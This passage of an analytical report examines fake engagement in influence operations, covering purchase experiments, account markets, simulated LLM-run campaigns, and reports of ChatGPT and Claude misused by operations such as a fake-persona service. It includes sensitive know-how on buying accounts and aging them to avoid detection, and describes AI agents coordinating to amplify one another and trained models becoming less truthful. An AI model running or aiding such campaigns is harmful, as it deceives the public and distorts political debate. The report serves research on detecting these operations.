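The managers may know that the numbers are inflated and not mind, because they want activity. The agency's plan for 2026 fits this reading. *Projects 2026*, the Khodorkovsky blog's translation of the leaked file, lists monthly targets of 230 texts, 500 images and 300 social media posts for a planned set of four fake think-tank websites. An AI news project aimed at France must produce 540 videos a month. The file sets no target for how many people should read or watch this material. Baker and Bengani (2026) also reviewed leaked files on the project for Bloomberg, in *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*.

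One project does include measurement. The agency would collect posts from 10,000 accounts, which Laine and colleagues describe as those of opinion leaders, and analyze each month how narratives spread among them. It would also post 2,000 messages a month to inject its own narratives. If it measured the spread only among opinion leaders it did not control or pay, its own posts would not count, and the result could be a fairly good signal. Another project would promote edited encyclopedia articles in search engines through "behavioral factors", which in Russian search marketing often means simulated visits and clicks. Visitor counts for those articles would then be a poor measure of human readership.

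According to a leaked message, the more influence campaigns Russia takes part in around the world, the stronger its image as a global power becomes. If the goal is to strengthen that image, a folder of alarmed Western news articles is a reasonable measure of success, but it is misleading if the goal is to reduce German support for Ukraine. Laine and colleagues note, however, that many of the files have no clear author. If an official wrote the message, it explains what the client wanted, but if the agency wrote it, it may just be a sales pitch for more campaigns.

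Other evidence suggests that at least some managers cared about results. Somebody chose poll numbers as performance indicators, which would be strange if the client only wanted to see memes. Sofia Zakharova, an official in the presidential administration who helped oversee the agency, also seems to have taken signs of success seriously. At a meeting in September 2023, she boasted that "the Americans" had published a story about child abductions that "our new team" had fabricated.

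Zakharova's boast also shows that officials may share the contractor's incentive. In the leaked chats, she waits for approval from a superior she calls "SVK", the initials of Sergei Kiriyenko, the administration's first deputy chief of staff. An official who has backed a project looks better if it succeeds, so she has little reason to question a flattering report before passing it on. The person at the top might then believe numbers that everyone below privately doubts.

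If managers only want activity, inflated engagement counts cannot mislead them much. If they believe the counts, the inflation is more likely to distort budgets than the wording of posts, as with the recommendation to expand into Italy and Spain. The agency was still planning eight projects for 2026 after Western sanctions and an embarrassing leak, which fits both a client who believed its reports and one who did not care whether they were true.

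## Purchased accounts, likes and views

An operator that buys engagement can correct its counts by subtracting the amount it ordered, but only if the seller delivers exactly that amount and the platform removes none of it. Researchers have tested both conditions by buying engagement.

### What arrived

The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence (NATO StratCom COE), a research centre in Riga, has run such experiments since 2019. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) reports the latest one, which ran from September to November 2025. The researchers published 126 non-political posts from 28 fake accounts on Facebook, Instagram, X, TikTok, YouTube, Bluesky and the Russian network VKontakte, and ordered engagement from ten sellers. About 30,000 accounts delivered 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares.

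The researchers put the cost at €252. They give the same total for a separate test with ads, so one of the figures may be wrong. Prices were low in any case, and €10 could buy 156,000 views on X.

These posts were unlikely to attract a real audience, so sellers and platforms caused almost all the changes in their counts. On average, about 76.5% of the ordered engagement arrived within 72 hours, down from about 96% in 2024. The researchers take the slower delivery as a sign that platforms are detecting more fake engagement. TikTok and Instagram orders mostly arrived within two days, while VKontakte orders took longest.

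Suppose the campaign against the trade agreement orders 100 fake replies for each of its two posts, to treat them equally. After three days, the farmer post has received all 100, but the student post has received only 76. With their 20 and 40 real replies, the totals are 120 and 116. Subtracting 100 from each leaves 20 and 16, which still wrongly ranks the farmer post first. Once the last 24 replies arrive, the student post leads 140 to 120, but a program that chose its next batch after three days is already writing more farmer posts.

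Late delivery distorts a comparison between two posts when one order is delayed more than the other. The published results are mostly averages for whole platforms, so it is unclear how much delivery varies between posts on the same platform. The best clue is a test in which researchers ordered the same engagement for AI-generated and handmade posts. It arrived faster for the AI-generated posts on X and Instagram, and faster for the handmade ones on Facebook, YouTube and VKontakte. A campaign comparing the two styles could have seen one take an early lead on each platform even if no real person had reacted. The researchers suspect that Facebook, YouTube and VKontakte are better at spotting AI-generated manipulation. But if they spread the posts evenly, each platform had only about nine of each kind, so the differences may be due to chance.

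Comments on ads varied far more between platforms. For every 100 comments ordered, an average of 340 appeared on Instagram within three days, about 25 on X, 21 on YouTube, fewer than one on Facebook and none on TikTok. Anyone who ran the same ad on all five and ranked the platforms by comments would conclude that it had provoked the strongest reaction on Instagram.

The ads test also produced a better signal of audience interest. The researchers bought only the comments and expected the ads to attract views and likes naturally. They got 17,442 bought comments, 206,234 views and 200 likes, or about one like per thousand views. If the views and likes came mostly from real people, the low rate of likes shows that the audience was indifferent. The number of comments measures only how many the sellers managed to post.

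### Old counts keep changing

The researchers checked how much of the engagement on their posts remained after four weeks and how many of the accounts behind it had disappeared after five.

| Platform | Bought engagement still online after four weeks | Accounts gone after five weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Bluesky | 100% | 55% |
| Instagram | 84% | 22% |
| Facebook | 79% | 39% |
| VKontakte | 70% | 96% |
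| TikTok | 68% or 83% (the report gives both) | 4% |
| YouTube | 56% | 55% |
| X | 43% | 82% |

VKontakte removed almost all the accounts but left most of their engagement in place, and Bluesky left all of it. YouTube has long been able to do the reverse. *In a World That Counts* (2015) describes a system at Google that could delete an account's fake engagement from a given day without deleting the account. A buyer therefore can't tell how many likes still count by checking which accounts still exist.

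In 2020, more than 90% of the bought engagement was still there after four weeks on every platform in the test except X, so removals mattered less than they do now. If a campaign bought the same number of likes for every post and compared its June posts with its March posts, the March posts would have lost some of their fake likes. The June posts would look better even if the messages had not improved, and a program tracking its own results could wrongly record the difference as progress.

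Platforms may also remove fake engagement from some posts and not others. After the researchers showed TikTok a sample of their manipulated posts, TikTok removed the fake activity from those posts but not from the rest. In a real campaign, people are probably more likely to report a post that angers them, so a post could lose its fake likes because it got a reaction.

Removing fake engagement promptly and completely would help a campaign that wanted to learn, because it would leave an accurate count of the real responses. After partial removal, the count still includes some fake responses, and the campaign can't correct it by subtracting the number it bought.

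*What They Do in Shadows* (2014), an early study of the Twitter follower market, found that bought followers rarely retweeted or mentioned the accounts they followed. Such followers distort any measure that divides likes by followers, but not a comparison of likes between two posts. *Followers or Phantoms?* (2014) notes that some sellers guaranteed that followers would stay for at least a year. To keep that promise, a seller presumably has to replace followers the platform removes, so the buyer's count can rise on a day when the buyer has posted nothing.

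### Bots with other customers

The accounts that supplied fake engagement to the NATO researchers mostly promoted cryptocurrency scams, advertising and other non-political material. But some on X reposted criticism of the Biden administration, and some on Bluesky followed accounts critical of Donald Trump. Hundreds of Facebook bots followed pages that presented themselves as Chinese news sources and showed missile launches and warships. Instagram was the only platform where the researchers saw no political amplification.

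Fake accounts may also follow or repost accounts that nobody paid them to promote. Something similar seems to happen on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. GitHub users can give a project a star, which works as both a like and a bookmark, and some people buy stars. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) found that many highly popular projects had a relatively small number of fake stars, and inferred that fake accounts star these projects to look normal and avoid detection.

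If bots on social media do the same, a campaign can receive likes from a seller it has never dealt with, and an analyst could wrongly accuse it of buying them. On GitHub, bots used this camouflage on projects that were already popular, so it would rarely affect an operation that nobody notices. It would matter more for a post that had just become popular, when the campaign most needs to know who is responding.

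Payment data suggests that sellers have many small customers rather than a few government clients. Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit analysed the cryptocurrency payments from the NATO experiment. One seller's address had received 1,307 payments since July 2023, worth about $123,714, or an average of about $95 each. Another seller, probably based in Russia, had received 681 payments averaging about $390, and its business fell sharply after the election year of 2024. These figures do not show how many customers each seller had, because one customer can make many payments and a seller can use several addresses.

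Fake accounts also join conversations that a campaign might monitor to gauge public opinion. In an analysis included in the NATO report, Cyabra, a company that sells bot detection, examined 3,622 profiles discussing the Russian drone incursion into Poland in September 2025 and classified 22% of them as inauthentic. Even if the true share was half that, software summarising the conversation's mood would have mixed a lot of text from other operations with the opinions of real people.

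### The supply of accounts

Every bought like needs an account, and most platforms require a code sent to a phone number to open one. Some businesses sell access to numbers that can receive these codes. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) introduced an index of what these businesses charge. The index covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms, according to *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), the *Science* paper that presents it.

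In the year to July 2025, verifying an account cost an average of $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. Worldwide, the average was $0.08 for Facebook and $0.10 for X and Instagram. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that the average price of a ready-made account ranged from under one cent to about 72 cents, depending on the platform.

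The Cambridge team also found that in the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, but it found no link with elections for platforms such as Facebook and Instagram. Its explanation is that Telegram and WhatsApp accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so an operation needs local ones, while a Facebook account registered in Russia can post about an American election without most users noticing. This makes sense, though prices can also rise because supply falls. The index can't show who bought the verifications or how the accounts were used.

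A purchase may also fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large supplier and over 90% of the time with another. The Israeli company IntelEye bought 10,000 accounts, of which only about 1,000 worked, possibly because it had a poor supplier.

In August 2026, Meta reported that it had disabled more than 575,000 fake Facebook accounts, most of them created in Pakistan and dormant. It classified the case as fraud and scams, not coordinated inauthentic behaviour, so the accounts may have had no connection to influence operations. A script seems to have created them in bursts, and Meta thinks the owners were probably storing them so that they would look older and more trustworthy by the time they were used. Meta thinks it most likely that one group makes the accounts and another uses them, although a single group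 could do both.

Dormant accounts are hard to detect because they do so little. Their names helped expose these ones, because software had assembled them from Hindi letters without regard for the language. Meta compares one of the names to calling somebody "SSSSS KKKKK".

Stored accounts don't distort anyone's feedback while they sit idle, but they could make fake engagement harder for outsiders to recognise later. OpenAI noticed the accounts Doppelganger used to reply on 9GAG partly because most of them shared a creation date. If an operation bought accounts that had aged for two years in several batches, outsiders would not have that clue.

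### Influence operations that bought engagement

Investigators have documented only a few clear cases, and most are supported only by a sentence or two in a platform's report. The most relevant is STOIC, an Israeli firm whose accounts replied to one another with text from ChatGPT. Meta wrote in 2024, in a passage that TechSpot quotes, that the campaign also appeared to have bought likes and followers from Vietnam. STOIC therefore seems to have had two kinds of fake engagement at once, the replies that OpenAI identified and the purchases that only Meta noticed.

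Spamouflage may have relied on a similar supply. Nextgov's *Meta report spotlights ‘largest known’ foreign influence effort across social media platforms* (2023) describes the Chinese operation as relying on what were presumably fake-engagement farms in Vietnam, Bangladesh and Brazil. The network that Meta traced to France and Spain in 2026 used some fake profiles that appeared to come from account farms. This evidence concerns bought accounts, and Meta does not report that the network bought likes.

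The best-known case is Romania's 2024 presidential election, in which Călin Georgescu, a little-known candidate, won the first round with almost 23% of the vote. According to DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate preceded by Telegram and TikTok engagement* (2024), a court annulled the result after the release of intelligence documents alleging covert, paid influence campaigns. That December, TikTok removed a network of 27,217 accounts that promoted Georgescu and the AUR party. VSquare quotes TikTok as saying that the network ran through a provider of fake engagement. The accounts had a total of 70,800 followers, an average of fewer than three each.

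This is good evidence that somebody used a commercial service to promote Georgescu, but not that the service won him votes. The accounts had so few followers that they could hardly have spread his message to their own audiences. They relied more on comments, which might have made his support look larger or led TikTok to show videos to more people, but neither the size of the network nor its removal shows whether that happened.

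Engagement counts were a poor guide to the result of the 2025 rerun. Democracy Reporting International's *323 murky accounts and one denied candidacy* found that TikTok accounts linked to George Simion of AUR had about four times the average engagement of those linked to Nicușor Dan, who won the runoff with 53.8%. The researchers warn that some or even much of the engagement they counted may have been fake, but they did not measure how much. A campaign using these figures to judge its progress would have needed to know the fake share.

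### Whether bought engagement brings real attention

The purchase experiments measure how much engagement sellers deliver and how much platforms remove, not how many more people see a post as a result. There is little evidence on influence operations, and the most useful studies are about software, crowdfunding and Reddit.

Hao He and colleagues detected about 6 million suspected fake stars on GitHub between 2019 and 2024 and compared projects' fake and real stars month by month. A 1% increase in fake stars was associated with about 0.07% more real stars the next month and 0.03% more the month after. A 1% increase in real stars was associated with roughly five times as much growth, 0.36% and 0.15%. After two months, the increase in fake stars was associated with about 0.04% fewer real stars, while the association for earlier real stars stayed positive.

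Even the small early gain may be overstated. The detector caught 76% of the accounts in a malware campaign already known to use fake stars. If it missed about a quarter of such accounts elsewhere, some of the stars it counted as real were bought. The researchers caution that the results are only correlations, since an inexperienced developer might both buy stars and write software that few people want.

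Wessel, Thies and Benlian (2015), in *A Lie Never Lives to be Old*, found a similar pattern on the crowdfunding sites Kickstarter and Indiegogo. After an unnatural jump in a project's Facebook likes, the number of people backing it rose very briefly and then fell below its earlier level. Backing a project costs money, so bots are a less likely explanation for the rise than for extra likes. But someone who buys likes may also send emails or advertise in the same week, and that could have brought in the backers.

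*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) avoids that problem by assigning votes on Reddit at random. Over several months in 2013 and 2014, the researchers gave about 31,000 new posts one artificial upvote each and left a similar number alone. Four days later, the upvoted posts had scores 11% higher on average, not counting the artificial vote. An artificial upvote did not raise the average score of comments, but an artificial downvote cut comments' scores by 37%.

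This experiment is the strongest evidence that a fake vote can attract real ones, because random assignment rules out most other explanations. But the researchers used their own program instead of a seller, and a single vote is much harder for a platform to detect than a hundred. The average also depends heavily on a few very popular posts. The result fits with Fakey, in which higher displayed counts made players more willing to share questionable articles. It also doesn't conflict with the finding of Boichak and colleagues that orchestrated amplification mostly failed to reach new audiences, because a post can get more votes from people who would have seen it anyway.

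If the pattern on GitHub and the crowdfunding sites also holds for propaganda, a campaign that bought likes and checked its real engagement a week later would record the gain but not the loss that followed. It would then have reason to buy more likes.

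## Simulated campaigns and AI agents that interact with each other

Operators who buy likes for a campaign can count what happens next, but they can't find out what would have happened that week without the likes. Researchers who simulate a campaign can make this kind of comparison, because they can run the same invented population with and without the campaign. They also know which accounts are fake and can read every simulated user's opinion directly. However, the simulated users are software and may not react as people would.

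### A campaign with a matched baseline

IO Factory, a simulator that Schroeder and co-authors presented in August 2026, has an audience of simulated civilians. Operator agents run the campaign's public accounts, and a manager with no public account sends them instructions. A language model, Gemma 4 31B, chooses the agents' actions and writes their posts.

Each civilian has a score from 0 to 10 for every opinion the researchers track. A post can change that score only if the civilian sees it. The model then rates how relevant and persuasive the post is and classifies the direction in which it pushes the opinion. A fixed formula multiplies the persuasiveness by the model's confidence, the civilian's trust in the source and several other weights.

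The researchers tested two campaigns. One tried to increase both support for eating insects and trust in Russia, and the other tried to lower trust in public institutions. They ran each campaign 13 times with 10,000 civilians and 1,000 operators, and paired every run with a baseline that had the same civilians but no operators or manager. The main outcome is the "lift":

lift = change in civilians' average score with the campaign − change without it

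The researchers reversed the sign for the campaign against public institutions, so a positive lift always means movement toward the campaign's goal. The average covers only civilians, so the operators' own scores can't raise it.

| | Insects and Russia | Public institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Lift | 0.132 (insects), 0.130 (Russia) | 0.336 |
| Engagement rate, with standard deviation | 2.009 ± 0.421 | 1.759 ± 0.362 |
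| Civilians with a recorded interaction involving an operator | 49.4% | 49.4% |
| Civilians' posts on the topic at the end | 1.0% (insects), 2.9% (Russia) | 42.6% |

All three lifts were statistically significant, though small on a ten-point scale. The campaign with the lower engagement rate had about two and a half times the lift. This comparison shows only that engagement and effect are separate quantities. It can't establish that higher engagement goes with a smaller effect, because the campaigns differed in topic, direction and number of aims. Their engagement rates also overlap, and with 13 runs each, the gap of 0.25 is only about 1.6 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance.

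The researchers also don't define the engagement rate or say whether it includes the operators' own likes and comments. If it does, part of the rate measures the campaign's own activity.

Insects and Russia make a better comparison, because the same civilians encountered both topics in the same runs. The lifts were almost identical, but civilians wrote roughly three times as many posts about Russia. Counting mentions would therefore have made the Russia messages look much more effective. The researchers did not count mentions in the baseline runs, so the civilians may have talked more about Russia anyway, which would be another reason not to rank messages by mentions.

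### What the simulated manager knows

The manager regularly receives a summary of the campaign, including how far the civilians' opinions have moved. Olejnik explains in *How we built and ran the first fully autonomous information operation* that the system used these measurements in later decisions. Real campaigns have no such measurements. In the simulation, the opinion scores come only from the civilians, so fake engagement can't be mistaken for a change in their opinions.

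Even with this signal, the manager can't determine how much of the movement the campaign caused, because the researchers compare a run with its baseline only after both have finished.

It is also unclear how much the feedback helped. The main comparison is between a campaign with feedback and no campaign. Most of the movement occurred while the operators were first publishing content or, in the campaign against public institutions, while they were amplifying it. Both phases come before the manager reviews progress and adapts, although the manager can send the campaign back to an earlier phase. Much of the movement may therefore have come from exposure to the content rather than from learning from feedback.

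Olejnik, the lead author of the IO Factory paper, writes that AI systems can now operate a whole information campaign. The paper's runs support this for a simulated platform, but he and his co-authors state in the paper that the results do not estimate real-world persuasion.

### How a simulation could test contamination

IO Factory could test the effect of fake engagement directly if the researchers varied the feedback the manager sees. In some runs, the manager would see opinion scores, as it does now. In others, it would see civilians' likes and replies alone, a total that also included the operators' own, a total with unrelated bots added, or no feedback. The researchers would still compute the lift over civilians, so they would have a clean measure of the result even when the manager did not.

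The researchers would also have to control how the fake replies were distributed. The same number of replies could be spread evenly, arrive in random bursts or go mostly to the weaker message, and learning theory predicts different damage in each case. To check whether the manager chose correctly, the researchers would need to include messages whose relative strength they already knew, such as the farmer's and the student's posts. They would also need to vary the number of viewers.

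Finally, a test would have to let fake engagement help the campaign as well as mislead it. IO Factory's formula has no separate term for how popular a post looks, so fake likes do not by themselves make a post more convincing. A test that left out this benefit could make fake engagement look more harmful to the campaign than it is.

### Models trained on simulated readers

IO Factory's manager adapts by changing its instructions to the operators. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) instead used audience feedback to retrain the models that write the messages. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the social media task, a model wrote two posts about the same news article. GPT-4o mini played twenty readers, each with a biography, who commented on the posts and chose one. El and Zou trained the model on the posts that most readers preferred. In a second version, the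 model also learned to predict the readers' comments.

They then tested the models on 1,024 new articles. With the second method, Qwen's posts beat those of the untrained model in 57.5% of comparisons, which El and Zou describe as a 7.5% gain in engagement. The share of Qwen's posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's posts won 52.4% of their comparisons, but the share containing disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

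None of this feedback was fake, because every choice came from the audience the model was meant to please. Qwen still became less truthful, so removing fake engagement from a campaign's data would not necessarily make its messages more truthful.

What the models learned depended heavily on how El and Zou described the readers. When they replaced the biographies with demographic details such as age, education and income, the average increase in social media disinformation across both models and methods fell from 71% to 9%, though the trained models still won more often than the untrained ones. This suggests that a campaign that learned from bots instead of voters could also end up with quite different messages.

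El and Zou also warn that simulated readers may be biased toward text that resembles their own style. This bias could also mislead a real campaign if language models write many of the replies it receives. The campaign might draw more favorable replies from language models without becoming more persuasive to people.

El and Zou checked one result with real people. Participants preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the 55.9% in the simulation. This is good evidence that simulated shoppers can predict which of two descriptions people prefer, but El and Zou didn't run the same test for news posts or election messages. Participants also had to pick one description, whereas someone scrolling through a feed can ignore both.

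### Operators that amplify one another

In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) studied how operators behave when they know about one another. They simulated 50 agents, all running on Llama 3.3 70B. Ten operators promoted a political candidate and a hashtag to 40 ordinary users, half of whom had views that fitted the campaign. The agents chose their actions partly based on the re-shares and comments their earlier posts had received.

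In one setting, the operators knew only their goal. In another, they also knew their teammates' names. In the last, they also reviewed their performance every five rounds and agreed on a strategy. The researchers ran each setting three times.

| | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' re-shares that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Operators' comments that went to teammates | 48% | 63% | 65% |
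| Sentiment score of comments between operators | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Re-shares from ordinary users per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments from ordinary users per operator post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

Even when the operators did not know who their teammates were, 82% of their re-shares went to teammates, compared with about 18% if they had re-shared other agents at random. This was presumably because they looked for posts that supported the candidate. A swarm can therefore make its own feedback misleading without anyone instructing it to. The person running it would still have a list of the accounts, but these agents did not, so they could not have subtracted one another's engagement.

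Giving the operators their teammates' names made them amplify one another more. One agent justified a re-share by noting that the post "has already gained engagement from several teammates". The agents themselves created the loop in which apparent success attracts more fake engagement. In the joint-strategy setting, they repeatedly recommended boosting whatever already had high engagement.

Software that rated the campaign by the tone of its comments could also have produced misleading results. The operators' comments to one another became warmer from one setting to the next, while ordinary users still wrote roughly one comment for every three posts.

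However, the amplification may have worked. Ordinary users re-shared 59% more per post in the joint-strategy setting than when the operators knew only their goal. But the audience did not become more diverse, and three runs per setting are too few to be confident about small differences. Orlando and colleagues also measured use of the hashtag rather than opinions, and note that using it does not imply agreement.

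The ordinary users in both simulations also encountered the campaign far more often than most real people would. Operators made up one in five accounts in this study and one in eleven in IO Factory. Some real operations, such as Corrupt Comment, got no replies. A simulated audience can't show whether real people would have noticed the campaign, because the researchers choose the number of operators and how the feed works.

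### A network where agents reply to agents

Moltbook, a site modelled on Reddit, launched in January 2026 for AI agents with many different owners. It offers a large public sample of automated accounts replying to one another, though it isn't an influence operation. However, Ayan (2026) points out in *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* that nobody can verify whether a given account is autonomous or has a person behind it.

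For *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the site's first 40 days. In 85.6% of the threads with comments, no comment got a reply, and 91.4% of authors never commented under their own posts. Reciprocity, the share of connections in which each agent had responded to the other, was 3.3%, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms.

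Other studies found similar patterns. Ayan measured a reciprocity of 2.7% over 61 days. In *Do Agents Repair When Challenged -- or Just Reply?* (2026), only about 5.7% of 10.7 million comments were replies to other comments. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026), which covered the first three and a half days, reported a reciprocity of 19.7%. Ayan's figure was about 2.7% in every week, so the difference may come from the method rather than the period studied.

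An analyst could look for the same signs under a suspicious post, such as many separate comments and almost no conversation. Reply speed is a less reliable clue. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the median first comment arrived after 55 seconds, while Ayan found a median of 18.5 minutes. The two studies cover overlapping periods, so the difference probably comes more from how the researchers collected or selected their data than from the agents.

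A campaign that tried to filter out bots by treating long, polite, relevant replies as signs of real interest would have favoured the bots. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 64.6% of comments did not support, dispute or rephrase the post. But Ayan found an average similarity in meaning of 0.182 between comments and posts, against 0.117 for random pairs, so the agents did tend to stay on topic. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) reports that Moltbook comments averaged 68 words, twice the average in human Reddit threads, and were less toxic.

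Comments were also concentrated on very few posts. In Ayan's data, 0.16% of posts received 52.8% of all comments, or about 1,700 each, while the rest averaged 2.4. A handful of bots wrote most of the comments in the largest threads, and these were usually short and formulaic. If a campaign had compared two posts by comment count, the difference could easily have reflected only which post those bots had found.

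One Moltbook post had 99,463 comments, according to the site, but only two upvotes. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute this mismatch to the instructions that agents downloaded from Moltbook every 30 minutes, which included a checklist that listed commenting but not upvoting. Agents' votes also had little to do with the text of the posts. For example, the correlation between a post's length and its upvotes was only 0.063, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

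Researchers disagree about whether the agents responded to this feedback. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, divided each agent's posts into batches and found that the next batch did not move closer to the posts with the most votes. The results looked the same when they shuffled the votes at random. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, concluded that agents did respond, because the agents posted more after their most upvoted post and drifted from their stated personas.

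Both findings could be right, since an agent can post more without changing what it writes. But Feng and colleagues measured the share of an agent's posts that came after its most successful one, so an agent whose best post happened to come early would score highly even if it ignored votes. Li and colleagues' test is more convincing on whether agents learned what to write.

Campaign agents might still behave differently, because their operators could tell them to learn from votes. Moltbook's agents ignored general advice, such as to upvote good posts, until it became an explicit step on their checklist. If a campaign added a step telling its agents to copy whatever got the most votes, they might well follow it, even if the votes had little to do with the content of the posts.

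## Operations that reached real people

Real operators have to find an audience, while simulated ones get one automatically. Most of the campaigns that OpenAI and Meta have described reached few people beyond their own accounts. Nimmo, who had joined OpenAI by 2024, saw reaching people as the main problem that AI does not solve. He said in a story carried by Michigan Public (2024) that models help with volume and translation, but operators still struggle if they can't put the content in front of people in a credible way.

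A few operations have reached real people. They are the best evidence against treating feedback contaminated by fake engagement as a general barrier, because a hundred fake likes hardly matter among ten thousand real ones.

### Contact with tens of thousands of accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a fake-persona service that appears to have had clients in several countries. The service ran more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook, each with its own political leaning. Claude wrote their comments and decided whether a persona should like, share, comment on or ignore someone else's post. The personas engaged with tens of thousands of authentic accounts. None of their posts went viral, but that isn't a sign of failure, because the operator wanted sustained contact and mostly promoted moderate views.

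However, the figure counts accounts that the service engaged with, so it doesn't show how much feedback the service received. Some of those people may never have noticed. Corrupt Comment also had contact with real people in this sense, and nobody answered. The decisions that Anthropic describes came before any response. Claude judged each post against the client's political aims, which it could do without knowing how people had reacted to earlier comments.

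If enough people did answer, tens of thousands of contacts could reveal large differences in how often people answer different kinds of comments. Suppose the service contacted 4,000 people for each of five clients. By the sample sizes given earlier, one client's contacts would be enough to distinguish a 2% answer rate for formal comments from a 4% rate for friendly ones, but all five clients' contacts combined would not be enough to distinguish 2% from 2.5%.

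An operation's own posts can draw replies from anyone, including spam bots, but a comment under a real person's post is more likely to get an answer from that person or their readers. Third-party bots would therefore probably be a smaller problem for this service than for Sneer Review. But a friendly answer may only show that the persona was polite. A gradual change in someone's position over months of conversation would be better evidence of influence, although that person would have read many other things in those months.

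### Six posts from one prompt

Even when every view is real, view counts can depend more on the account than on the message. The clearest example is Fish Food, an operation described in OpenAI's February 2026 report. Its ChatGPT accounts had links to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. One user generated batches of English comments, which then appeared on accounts with no declared connection to Rybar.

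In one case, a single prompt produced seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The most-viewed tweet got over 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least-viewed got 57 on an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concluded that the difference was more likely due to follower counts than to AI having written the text.

A campaign that ranked the six tweets by views would mostly have ranked the accounts that posted them. Suppose the large account had posted the farmer's message and the small one the student's, with the reply rates used earlier (0.2% for the farmer and 0.4% for the student). The farmer would get about 300 replies, while the student would have an 80% chance of getting none, despite having the better message. Removing fake engagement wouldn't help, because this example has none. Dividing replies by views wouldn't help much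 either, because zero replies from the student's 57 viewers is compatible with almost any plausible reply rate.

Dividing views by followers makes the comparison fairer. The large account got about 0.25 views per follower and the small one about 0.07, so a gap in views of more than 2,600 to one shrinks to less than four to one. Better wording could explain the remaining gap, but so could the time of day, the share of followers who still use X, or one influential person sharing the tweet, and two tweets aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

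Real reach and self-amplification can also occur in the same operation. OpenAI found four Telegram posts that matched texts from one of Fish Food's batches. The second quoted the first, and the fourth quoted the third. Someone who saw only the quotations could have mistaken them for independent interest. On a channel with tens of thousands of real readers, two such quotations would barely affect the view count, but they could make up all of the visible discussion. How much they distort a campaign's feedback therefore depends on whether it measures views or discussion.

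### Editors as an audience

The results of No Bell, another operation in the February report, differed greatly between social media and the press. Its operator, probably in Russia, used ChatGPT to write posts and long articles about African geopolitics. One of its Facebook Pages had about 3,000 followers when Meta removed it, and three newly created ones had almost none. Another Page was called "Farmtown5" before it became "Kenya Watchtower", which suggests the operation got it from an unrelated supplier. Any followers who came with it would have been a poor guide to Kenyan opinion, even if they were real.

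The articles did better, appearing on African news sites that included South Africa's *Sunday Independent*. OpenAI found 53 under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from the University of Bergen, but found no credible evidence that he exists. OpenAI placed No Bell towards the low end of Category Four because of these articles.

No Bell had a feedback loop of a kind. The operator sometimes entered instructions in Russian that they attributed to their manager, including edits and detailed comments on the articles. Fake likes could not distort this feedback, but it showed only what the manager liked, not how readers responded.

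An Iranian operation that OpenAI named Bogus Bylines used ChatGPT to polish articles about the war between the United States and Iran and to write pitches to editors from seven invented authors. One of them, "Ervin B. Hoskins", got a column into a small Florida newspaper (Mina, 2026, *Iran's Borrowed Faces*). OpenAI found almost 100 articles under the seven names in roughly a dozen outlets. The operation also generated batches of social media comments, which drew little engagement.

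An editor's decision is in some ways a good signal, because it usually comes from a person who has read at least part of the text, and an unrelated bot is unlikely to accept an article. But editors are not the audience, and a campaign that learned from acceptances would get better at writing what small outlets want to publish. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the published articles often drew few comments or reactions, so the Iranian operators had little feedback from readers even though they had reached real outlets.

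Some acceptances are weaker evidence of an article's appeal than others. One of the invented authors posted in the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where anyone can sign up and staff do not review posts before publication. The figure of almost 100 also includes syndicated articles, so several appearances may reflect one editor's decision. In an earlier case, OpenAI found that a Chinese operation had planted long articles critical of the United States in Latin American media, possibly in part by paying for publication. Paid placements, like purchased likes, reflect the operation's spending and are little evidence of an article's appeal.

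### Dark Clark's claims and the public record

OpenAI exposed Bogus Bylines together with Dark Clark, a Russian operation that targeted Latin America and mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Dark Clark's operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to an unidentified superior. They had the same reasons to exaggerate as the Social Design Agency, but in this case OpenAI could check some of their claims against what happened.

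The reports described a research platform called the Social Research Center, led by an invented persona, "Mia Clark". Because the reports also discussed wages, hiring and firing, OpenAI concluded that the operators probably controlled the center rather than just observing it. Its employees in Latin America apparently did not know that they worked for a Russian group.

In their most striking claim, the operators said that in May 2026 they had posed as a regional education authority and told schools in Lima to hold events about Ukraine that referred to Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. The Peruvian outlet *Extra* reported that one such event took place. A Polish news report followed, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested banning the entry of people who professed support for Bandera.

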